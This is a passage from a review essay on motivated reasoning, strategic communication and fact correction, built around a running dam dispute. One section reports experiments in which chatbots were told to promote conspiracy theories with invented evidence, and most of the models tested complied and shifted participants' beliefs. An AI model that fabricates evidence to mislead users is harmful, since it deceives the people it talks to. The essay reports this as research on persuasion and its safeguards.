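Democrats and Republicans differ in both what they know and what they want, so it is hard to tell which of the two drives their partisan bias. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, avoided this problem by giving people new loyalties at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave over 600 Americans a sham personality test that supposedly placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged the truth of statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece."

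The researchers measured separately how well people told true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted statements in general. For example, a member of Team Spain might accept 70% of true statements that flatter Spain and 50% of false ones, but only 50% of true statements that flatter Greece and 30% of false ones. She is equally good at telling true from false in both cases but has a lower threshold for accepting praise of Spain.

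In two experiments with a total of 1,411 people, participants had a lower threshold for accepting statements that suited their team, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge. This is good evidence that loyalty alone can bias what people accept. It doesn't show how much of the gap between real parties comes from loyalty, because party members are more attached to their side than members of Team Spain were, and they also differ in what they know. An answer of "true" also doesn't show how firmly someone believes the statement.

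### Does it matter what people learn first?

Correct updating does not depend on the order of the evidence. If one report multiplies the odds by 4 and another by 1/2, the odds double whichever comes first. This is true even if one piece of information changes what the other means, as long as the person ends up with both. But someone who knows which conclusion she wants before the facts arrive can neglect the unwelcome ones, whereas someone who learns this only afterwards has already taken them in.

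Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this difference to test for motive with ordinary political information. They asked 1,500 Democrats and Republicans about six proposals from recent state ballots, such as introducing ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some participants two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a short reason for or against the proposal, either before or after the endorsements, and said how likely they would be to vote for it.

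In another experiment, with a new sample of 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned people to write an argument for or against each of three proposals. A persuasive argument could earn a bonus. Everyone read four pieces of information before writing, but only some people knew while reading which side they would argue.

| What participants learned | Effect on support if they learned it after the other information | Effect if they learned it before |
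|---|---|---|
| Their own party supported the proposal, rather than the other party | 12.5 points | 11.7 points |
| They would argue for the proposal, rather than against it | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |

Party endorsements had a large effect, but learning them first did not increase that effect. The estimate rules out an increase of much more than one point. Learning the endorsements first also made no clear difference to which reasons people remembered. Yet the same participants rated reasons about 10 points more persuasive when the reasons fitted their prior opinions. Researchers have often treated such ratings as a sign of motivated reasoning.

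By contrast, people who already knew which side they would argue when they read the information were influenced more by their assignment. Differences in knowledge or party cannot explain the extra 4.7 points, because the researchers assigned both the side and the order at random. A wish to please the experimenter does not easily explain them either, since everyone knew their side by the time they gave their final answer.

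To find the cause, Little and Nunnari asked people for their opinions after each piece of information. As people read, those who knew they would argue for the proposal became about 2 points more favourable relative to those who knew they would argue against it, which accounts for about half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use a helpful fact in their argument if they had known their side when they read it. The researchers chose these two analyses after the experiment, which makes them weaker evidence than the main result. In the planned memory test, knowing one's side had only a small effect, which could have been chance.

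The results fit Mercier and Sperber's view that one-sided reasoning comes from preparing to argue, but they do not show that people follow their party for good reasons. Someone who adopts her party's position out of pure loyalty will do so whether she learns it first or last, so the order test shows only that knowing the position did not change how people handled the other reasons. The proposals were also less divisive than abortion or immigration, where the parties' positions are so well known that researchers could hardly have varied the endorsements.

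### What people say would change their minds

Researchers can find out how much a fact should change people's opinions by asking them. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) did this with 2,000 Americans and nine political issues in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*. *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information*, in the UCLA Anderson Review, gives an example. Participants learned that the two largest cities with Democratic mayors had 6.7 murders per 100,000 people, and guessed the rate for the two largest cities with Republican mayors. The answer was 13.5. Some participants learned the answer and then said whether Democratic mayors' policies cause crime. Others said what they *would* think if the answer were 13.5. A control group gave its opinion without hearing the answer.

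Across the issues, people who imagined learning the facts gave clearly different opinions from the control group, while those who actually learned them did not differ statistically from that group. The difference between imagined and actual change came mainly from people who would find the fact unwelcome, who in the case of murder rates were mostly Republicans.

Lilley and Wheaton conclude that motivated reasoning is pervasive, but people may simply be bad at predicting how their opinions will change. The hypothetical group considered three possible figures for each issue in turn, which may have encouraged them to give three different opinions. Poor prediction alone would not obviously explain why unwelcome facts produced most of the gap, so the results favour motive. The evidence would be stronger if the study had randomly assigned the motive itself.

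When people in the hypothetical group later learned the true figure, most of the bias disappeared on the question they had already answered, but it was undiminished on a closely related one. A week later, much of it had returned on the original question too. Getting the two towns to declare in advance what a study would prove might therefore help, but they would have to be specific and write it down.

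### Are better reasoners more biased?

Kahan and colleagues tested his prediction about skilled reasoners by showing people tables that are easy to misread. Suppose crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned handguns and in 45 of 50 that didn't. The number 150 makes the ban look successful. But crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 90% of those without, so the table counts against the ban. Researchers can reverse the correct answer by swapping the labels.

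People who were good with numbers were more likely to find the right answer in a table about a skin cream. When the table was about gun control, Democrats and Republicans who were good with numbers disagreed the most. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. A skilled person may do the division needed to check the obvious answer only when she dislikes that answer.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a similar experiment by Kahan, in which participants took a test of analytic thinking. Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics do. Participants thought the test more valid when they were told that their own side scored higher, especially if they had scored well themselves. The paper cites six other studies with similar results and one exception, by Lind and colleagues in 2018.

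The pattern could also come from prior belief. Someone who follows the evidence on gun control closely has more reason to check a table that contradicts it. To separate the explanations, Tappin and colleagues compared people's final beliefs with what Bayes' rule required. In their first study, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each estimate, they saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew would be correct two-thirds of the time. "TRUE" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2, and someone who started at 0.50 should have moved to 0.67. A biased person would move too far after welcome signals or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

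In this study and a second one, Tappin and his co-authors found little evidence that analytic thinkers were more politically biased. The analytic thinkers' final beliefs were also closer to the correct ones than other people's were. This counts against the claim that skill generally makes bias worse. It does not refute the original result, because a one-word signal, unlike a table, gives skilled readers no chance to work out an answer that others miss.

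Kahan asked participants what they thought of the test, while Tappin and his co-authors measured what people believed afterwards. The two can differ, as with Coppock's progressive and her uncle. In Kunda's 1987 study, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but they still became substantially more worried about getting the disease.

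### Paying people to be accurate

Some people may support their side by reporting beliefs they don't hold, which researchers call cheerleading. If so, paying them for correct answers should make them more honest. In earlier experiments, payment consistently narrowed the gap between the parties, though by very different amounts. Most of those experiments used claims that had already circulated in the media, so participants might have known the truth but not reported it unless they were paid.

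Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, used claims that participants were unlikely to have seen before. They wrote 20 short messages based on obscure findings in social science, and reversed half of them. In an experiment with 350 people, some could gain 10 cents for each correct judgment and lose 10 cents for each mistake. This reduced the partisan gap by about a third. When the researchers raised the stakes to $1.50 with 402 new participants, the gap shrank by only 22%. For true messages, the results were:

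| | Judged welcome messages true | Judged unwelcome messages true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 63% | 33% | 30 points |
| $1.50 gained or lost per answer | 64% | 39% | 26 points |

The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each. In a final experiment with 592 people, anyone who was unsure could call a message false without gaining or losing money. In the strictest version, accepting a true message earned 50 cents and accepting a false one cost $1.50, so people should have accepted only messages they were more than 75% sure were true. Even then, most of the partisan gap remained.

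These results suggest that people sincerely believed most of what they said, but they don't show whether those beliefs came from motive or prior knowledge. Ann and Ben would both have told the pollster 0.29 if their money had depended on it. A liberal who has read many findings that suit liberals may reasonably expect the next one to do the same. It is also unclear why payment narrowed the gap, since it may have made some people more honest and others more careful.

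### Learning whom to trust

If distrust of the other party's sources is a prior belief, experience should correct it. In the three experiments of *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), people repeatedly received messages from sources in their own party or the other one, and found out afterwards which messages were right. At first they relied more on their own party's sources, but with experience this bias faded or reversed, as supporters of both parties learned to rely on whichever sources were accurate.

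The same thing would happen to someone who updated correctly from a partisan starting point. Suppose a Democrat trusts a Democratic source as if she had seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right, and a Republican source as if she had seen it get 4 out of 10 right. She then watches each source answer 20 more questions. The Democratic source gets 10 right and the Republican source gets 16. Her totals are now 17 out of 30, or 57%, for the Democratic source and 20 out of 30, or 67%, for the Republican source.

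People learned no more slowly when the messages were political, and paying them for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they already wanted to be right. They learned less well when they were less certain how reliable the sources were. Feedback in politics is usually slow and disputed, so reasonable initial distrust could last for years.

Other researchers found more resistance in *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, where 735 people judged political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source, received a fact-check, and judged each headline again. Features of the political setting distorted both what they learned about the headlines and which source they came to trust. Both sets of experiments gave people feedback, so feedback alone cannot be enough. People may also need to accept the fact-checker as a fair judge.

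### When motive comes into play

Motive may matter mainly when people have a side to defend, which would reconcile most of these results. Knowing their party's position changed how people handled the reasons about a ballot proposal when they expected to argue, but not when they only had to evaluate it. Kim found that opinion changes in civil settings almost perfectly matched a simulation of unbiased Bayesian learning, but those in hostile settings did not. A fisherman who reads the biologist's report at home may therefore take it in more fairly than one who reads it the night before he testifies at a hearing.

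Thaler's results are harder to fit in, because his participants favoured their party with no opponent and nothing to argue. The bias he found looks small, but it would be noticeable if it applied to ordinary political messages. Suppose both towns read an article that blames the dam and has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. With a motive factor of 1.2, it would count as about 1.56 downstream and 1.08 upstream. People downstream would move from 0.80 to 0.86, and people upstream only from 0.20 to 0.21. In Coppock's experiments, however, opponents moved by similar amounts, so wishes probably have less influence when people have real information to think about, which Thaler's messages did not contain.

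Thaler's results may also differ from Little and Nunnari's because the topics were different. Thaler asked about crime, guns and race, where people already knew what their side wanted to be true. Kahan could also argue that party endorsements of an obscure proposal don't test the loyalties that matter to people. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, he doubts that many people define themselves by ideological groups, and treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups they do belong to.

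Lilley and Wheaton's results conflict more directly with Kim's. Their participants' opinions hardly changed after learning a true fact, while Kim's participants moved several points towards unwelcome evidence. A single statistic may be less persuasive than an article that explains what it means, but that would not explain why Lilley and Wheaton's participants expected to be persuaded.

One proposed remedy is to have people judge a study's methods before they see its results. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports that hiding the results makes evaluations less partisan. This would stop both towns from adjusting their standards to suit the answer, but it could not show why they had been adjusting them, because Ann had a good reason to trust the biologist less once she saw the result.

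A better test would combine the strengths of several of these experiments. Researchers could ask Democrats and Republicans to estimate the probability that disputed claims about crime or guns are true, then show them signals of known accuracy and pay them for accurate final estimates. Some participants would have no side to argue, while others would be randomly assigned one to defend and told which it was either before or after they saw the signals.

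If prior belief explains the resistance, people's final probabilities should follow from their own priors by Bayes' rule, whatever their party or task. If party loyalty alone distorts how people weigh new evidence, they should overweight welcome signals even when they have nothing to argue. If arguing is the cause, the bias should favor the side people are assigned, even when it opposes their own party, and should be strongest when they learn their side before seeing the evidence.

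The researchers should also vary the accuracy of the signals, from 50%, which is uninformative, to perhaps 80%. If partisans with nothing to argue favoured their side at 50% but not at 80%, they would be relying on their wishes only when they lacked evidence, and Thaler's and Coppock's results would be compatible. If the bias were just as large at 80%, better evidence would still move both sides in the same direction but would not remove the bias.

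## Can facts be shared when someone gains by deceiving?

In many of the experiments on motive, researchers told people how accurate each signal was. But the two towns have to rely on people with a stake in the answer, such as the dam's operator or a biologist whom the fishermen pay. Economists have studied how much a speaker can tell a listener when both know that the speaker might gain by misleading the listener. Much depends on whether the listener can check what the speaker says.

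### Talk that nobody can check

Suppose a river commission must decide how much water to release from a dam, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the fishermen's biologist knows the right amount, and the commission thinks every value is equally likely. The commission wants to release exactly the right amount, and its loss is the square of its error. The biologist wants 0.1 more than the right amount, and his loss is the square of the distance from that higher figure. Both sides know all this. His messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't directly affect either side's loss and the commission cannot check them.

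The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed situations of this kind. If the commission believed exact figures, the biologist would say 0.5 when the right amount was 0.4. If it learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by acting differently, the sender reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

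With two messages, "low" and "high", let *c* be the cutoff between them. The commission responds to each message with the middle of its interval, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". When the right amount is exactly *c*, the biologist must like both responses equally, or he would misreport values near the cutoff. The amount he wants, *c* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

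*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 0.25 + *c*/2, so *c* = 0.3.

The commission releases 0.15 when it hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 when it hears "above 0.3". If the right amount is 0.29, the biologist wants 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he has no reason to lie.

A third message would not be credible. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general rule for a mirror-image case. Here it means that each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the second and third intervals would have to be longer than 0.4 and 0.8, and they would not fit between 0 and 1. The same rule gives the limits for other biases:

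| Biologist's bias | Most messages he can credibly use | Cutoffs | Commission's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, the cutoff reaches zero and the biologist can say nothing credible. At smaller biases, his messages are vaguest for high figures, because he wants the commission to believe the figure is high.

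Nobody tells a successful lie in any of these cases. The commission hears only true statements and releases the right amount on average, but with a bias of 0.1 it cannot tell 0.4 from 0.9. The difference in motive makes the shared information coarser even without deception. This also hurts the biologist, whose average loss under cheap talk is about 0.041. If he could commit to reporting exact figures honestly, his average loss would be 0.01, from getting 0.1 less than he wants each time. The outcome can also be worse than the table shows, because there is always another equilibrium in which his reports carry no information and the commission ignores them.

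Oddly, an unreliable channel can improve communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) consider the same case with a bias of 0.1, but suppose that one message in 126 mistakenly arrives as "very low". The commission then responds to "very low" with a little more water than it otherwise would, in case the message is an error. That suits the biologist, so he becomes willing to use a third message honestly, and the commission's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The gain here is tiny, but for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, noise allows some communication where there would otherwise be none.

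People tell each other more than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment in which one player saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to another player, who chose an action. The sender wanted the action to exceed the true number by a gap that ranged from 0.5 to 4. As the gap grew, messages became less informative and receivers relied on them less, as the model predicts. But messages still carried information at a gap of 4, where the model predicts none. When senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.25, so a receiver who discounted the message could still learn something from it. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed what they heard, with no clear change over 31 rounds of practice.

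People who tell the truth do not necessarily value honesty for its own sake. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found that the vast majority of truthful messages in their strategic game were also the senders' best choices, given what they believed about their opponents.

### Evidence the listener can check

The dam's operator is in a different position if he holds an audited record that he can hide but not forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such verifiable evidence to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They argued that listeners will treat silence as bad news, so people with evidence will disclose it.

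Suppose an auditor grades trout survival below the dam from 1, the worst, to 5, the best, and each grade is equally likely. The operator wants the commission to think the grade is as high as possible. The argument works down from the top:

| Grades that might be behind silence | Average | Who would do better by showing the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | Operators with a 4 or 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Operators with a 3 |
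| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Operators with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

An operator with a 1 gains nothing by showing his record, but the commission can infer the 1 from his silence. Economists call this process unravelling. The commission needs to know only that he has a record and which way he wants to push its opinion; it doesn't have to trust him. A sender so biased that his unverifiable claims would be worthless may therefore reveal everything when his evidence can be verified.

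In practice people often keep bad records to themselves, and one reason is that disclosure may be expensive. If showing the record in the example costs the operator as much as 0.6 of a grade is worth to him, an operator with a grade of 2 would end up with 1.4 by showing it and 1.5 by keeping quiet. The process therefore stops there, and grades 1 and 2 stay hidden.

The commission may also be unsure whether a record exists. If half of all operators have never had an audit, most silent operators have no record to show. Operators with a 1 or 2 then stay silent too, and the commission should expect silent operators to average about 2.6, which makes the worst operators look nearly average. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that full revelation is never an equilibrium in its model when receivers don't know whether the sender is informed.

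Finally, listeners have to ask why they haven't been shown any evidence. If the commission ignores the operator's silence and keeps its estimate at 3, any operator with a 1 or 2 does better by saying nothing. Some receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment believed whatever a biased sender told them, so we can't assume that all listeners are suspicious enough.

### Misleading with true facts

In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer should still wonder which charts the salesman chose not to show.

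The same true facts can support very different conclusions, depending on how somebody chose them. Suppose the operator has readings from ten stations on the river. Each reading has a 0.40 probability of being good if the dam killed the fish, and 0.70 if something else did. He shows the commission three genuine good readings. If its prior for blaming the dam is 0.50, its posterior should be:

| How the operator chose the readings | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the dam is to blame |
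|---|---|---|
| He picked three stations at random | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| The form has room for three, and he picked good ones | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| He could have shown all ten, and showed every good one | 24 | 0.96 |

In the last case, the other seven readings must be bad. A fact-checker who checked the three readings individually would find nothing wrong, but a commission that treated them as a random sample would shift its view a long way in the wrong direction.

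People can also select facts earlier, by choosing what to learn. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender decides what to learn, and finds that the sender then reports everything he has learned. An operator could likewise put his meters only in fast water, or measure only in winter, and publish every figure. A rule requiring him to disclose all his records would change nothing, because he never recorded the damaging facts.

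### Why states fight when both would prefer a settlement

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a similar argument to explain why rational leaders might choose war. Suppose two states dispute 100 dollars, and each can pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both would prefer any split that gave each more than 30 dollars. Fearon showed that such settlements always exist if fighting is costly, the prize can be divided and neither side likes to gamble.

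The two sides may not see the settlements if they disagree about how strong each side is. If each is certain it will win, each values war at 80 dollars, and no division of 100 dollars can satisfy both. But Fearon follows Harsanyi in holding that rational leaders could disagree about the odds only if they had different information. Both sides could avoid a costly war by pooling what they know, so their failure to do so needs explaining.

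Suppose state A makes a final demand without knowing whether war would cost state B 20 dollars or 40. A tough B expects 30 dollars from fighting and a weak B expects 10. Either will accept an offer that matches what it expects from war. A can safely demand 70, or demand 90 and hope that B is weak. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, the larger demand is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 dollars on average, more than the safe 70, so A accepts a one in five chance of war. A tough B would like to warn A, but a weak B would give the same warning, so A would learn nothing.

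Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On the 21st, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings had little effect in Berlin. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing its war plans would have made it harder for Japan to win.

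Leaders can make a warning credible by doing something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking their reputation in public. However, these actions are convincing partly because they create a real risk of war. In a reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Private information can therefore explain how states miss a settlement without predicting when they will. Fearon notes that legal scholars explain costly lawsuits in much the same way, so the two towns could end up in court for the same reason. (His other main explanation, that one side may later break a deal, doesn't require any disagreement about facts.)

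### AI that argues for conspiracy theories

In these models, listeners know what the speaker wants, but people who talk to a chatbot may not know what its operator has told it to do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this situation with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its probability from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In all but one experiment, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. About 90% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check.

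| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The first two rows show no significant difference between promoting a theory and debunking it. In those experiments, participants also thought the AI gave stronger arguments and more new information when it promoted the theory. But debunking produced more very large changes, which the average doesn't show. With the unrestricted model, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

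Requiring accurate arguments cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to, and it often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Promotion still had some effect, even though only 6% of the claims for the theories were now false. Like the dam's operator with his three good readings, the AI could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context.

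Costello and colleagues added the fourth experiment after the first version of their paper appeared in January 2026. It also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points among people who talked to GPT-5.2 when it had that instruction. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three models in the experiment usually followed them.

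Corrections worked well. After the unrestricted GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants read that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, participants whose AI had argued against the theory also received a correction of anything false it had said, and they kept their new doubts. These corrections came immediately and were based on the full transcript, advantages that few victims of a real deception can expect.

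The researchers also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and to say how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. After the AI had argued against a theory, the proportion who said they would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who said they would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok had promoted the theory, the proportion who said they would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance, although both models had changed private beliefs by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

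### Does truth have an advantage?

These experiments are evidence against the idea that truth alone makes a claim more persuasive. A listener who can't check evidence during a conversation responds to how convincing it sounds, and a liar can invent evidence that sounds as convincing as he likes. This fits the earlier finding that the number of factual claims an AI makes predicts its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones.

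But each participant heard only one side before giving the first new rating. In an open argument, a listener hears both sides, and each speaker has an incentive to point out what the other made up. The corrections are the closest the experiments came to this, and the truth won easily, but the first AI had no chance to reply. A fairer test would have two equally capable models argue for and against a claim in front of the same person, each with time to answer the other. Researchers could vary whether that person can look up the evidence. If truth has an advantage that depends on checking, that advantage should be largest for people who can look things up, and it might disappear for those who can't.

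Participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, and most such theories concern events they could not investigate themselves. A false claim about something they could check, such as the depth of a river outside their window, would probably be less persuasive.

### What restores sharing, and at what cost

The most direct safeguard is to make reports verifiable. The two towns could run the meters together, so that neither had to trust the other's readings. Checking every report is expensive, but checking a random sample can be enough if the penalty is large. Suppose a false report gains the operator 100,000 dollars unless an inspector catches it, and inspectors catch one in ten. Lying loses money on average once the fine exceeds 900,000 dollars. A fine that large will also frighten honest operators who might make a mistake, and some may choose not to report at all.

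Penalties can restore the sharing of facts without making anyone's statements literally true. Suppose the commission later learns the right amount of water and charges the biologist a penalty equal to the square of his exaggeration. His best strategy is then to add 0.1 to every figure, and a commission that knows this can subtract 0.1 and recover the truth. Blume and colleagues mention a model by Navin Kartik and others in which lying carries a penalty and full revelation is possible, provided the scale has no upper end. On a scale that stops at 1, the biologist would run out of room to exaggerate. His average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.02, although he pays the penalty every year and deceives no one. The arrangement disadvantages a newcomer who reports honestly, because the commission will subtract 0.1 from her figures too.

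Repeated dealings can deter lying as a fine would. If the commission trusts the biologist's exact figures but will go back to believing only "above 0.3" or "below 0.3" after one lie, lying leaves him 0.01 better off this year and about 0.031 worse off every year afterwards. He then does better by being honest unless each year matters to him less than about a quarter as much as the year before. This works only if the lie is discovered soon enough, and it does little to deter a biologist who is about to retire. Concern for reputation can also do harm. In Fearon's account, a state may fight a war it would rather avoid so that others don't think it weak.

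Listeners can sometimes learn the truth without penalizing lies if they consult people with different interests. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) reports experiments in which the truth had two parts. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, even though neither sender shared the receiver's interests overall. In theory, each sender can be truthful about a different part. The commission might ask the fishermen which months matter most for spawning and ask the operator which months he can most cheaply spare the water, because neither side has much reason to lie about the question it is asked.

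None of these arrangements reveals facts that nobody collected. To collect such facts, the towns would have to agree where and when to measure before either knew the results. They would have to pay for stations that might never detect anything, and neither town could stop measuring when the results began to hurt its case.

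## Does agreement on facts lead to cooperation among people?

If the two towns ran the meters together and both accepted the result, they would still have to decide what to do about the gates. People who appeal to the facts usually assume that correcting someone's belief will change what that person wants, and that people with the same information will reach a deal more easily. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

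### When a corrected belief changes an attitude

Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one study they put the share at 28% when it was 12%, according to the politics site Good Authority. People who guess high also tend to have less favourable views of immigration, so one might expect a correction to soften those views.

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2016) used national surveys between 2006 and 2010 to test whether learning the size of the immigrant population changes people's views on immigration. Some people guessed how many of every 100 US residents were born abroad. Others guessed and then learned the Census Bureau's figure of about 12, and others learned the figure without guessing. Everyone then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (a lot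 more) to 5 (a lot fewer). The table compares the groups that learned the figure with the group that only guessed.

| Survey | What people learned | Change in support for restriction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The correct figure, after guessing | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | The correct figure, without guessing | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, first sample (957 people) | The correct figure, without guessing | +0.23 | 0.11 |
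| 2010, second sample (906 people) | The correct figure, without guessing | +0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2010, both samples | The correct figure, without guessing | +0.10 | 0.07 |

The first three results point in different directions, though any one of them alone might have looked like a discovery. Given the combined 2010 estimate, the correct figure is unlikely to have softened attitudes by more than about 0.04 points. Corrections worked no better on people who had guessed far too high. Telling people about immigrants in their own neighbourhood did not help either, nor did telling them about immigrants in the country illegally. On average, people thought immigrants in the country illegally made up 21% of the population, while researchers estimated 3%.

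The final version of the paper covers seven experiments over 11 years and reaches the same conclusion. People did take in the figure. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who saw it and by 11 points among those whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected, but the correction did not change attitudes. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give an estimate that fits that dislike.

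During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues randomly divided 2,480 voters into four groups (*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, 2020). One group read misleading statements by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen about refugees, one read official figures on the same points, one read both, and one read neither. Le Pen's statements raised the share who intended to vote for her by about 7 percentage points. Adding the official figures made voters better informed but did not bring her support back down. Reading only the official figures did not reduce her support either. The researchers think the figures drew attention to immigration, the subject Le Pen wanted voters to think about.

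A belief may be a reason for an attitude, in which case changing the belief would change the attitude, or a justification adopted later to suit it. Experiments that change the belief in a randomly chosen group can show that it was a reason. In a 2020 study, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth gave a random half of a large American sample research evidence that immigration had not harmed the job market. These people became less worried about jobs and more supportive of immigration, and more of them signed a petition in favour of it. For at least some of them, worry about jobs had been a reason for their earlier attitude.

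If a person's attitude doesn't change after a belief is corrected, however, the belief need not have been an excuse. Suppose a woman upstream wants the gates shut because she thinks the dam is harmless and because the hospital needs the power. Either reason would be enough for her. When a study convinces her that the dam killed the fish, she still wants the gates shut because of the hospital, though she was sincere about both reasons. Researchers could distinguish her from someone making excuses if they asked people for all their reasons before the correction. If someone mentions the hospital only after learning that the dam is harmful, it is probably an excuse.

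Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes*, call this kind of retreat "shifting goalposts". They gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and again found only a muted effect on attitudes. Immigrants' use of welfare is a common complaint, so this result is harder to explain than the failure of a population figure to change attitudes. Someone can easily want less immigration without having a particular number in mind.

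Facts about what immigrants are like seem to matter more than facts about how many there are. Good Authority mentions a study in which support for immigration rose when people received a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants learn English and do economically. Grigorieff, in *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants*, also considers it insufficient to correct only beliefs about the group's size. This fits the chatbot experiments, in which factual arguments moved political attitudes by several points. Persuaders choose facts that bear on the conclusion, rather than just correcting whatever the person got wrong.

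### One case file, two readings

People who want to settle a dispute and have the same information may still disagree about what it shows. The best-known demonstration is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer. Students negotiated in pairs over a road accident in which a driver had hit a motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had read them.

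The case left plenty of room for argument. Stark and Milyavsky, who later used the same file in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (2019), explain that nobody else saw the collision. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicted on whether the alcohol had affected him, and the motorcyclist may have been partly at fault.

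Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out the procedure:

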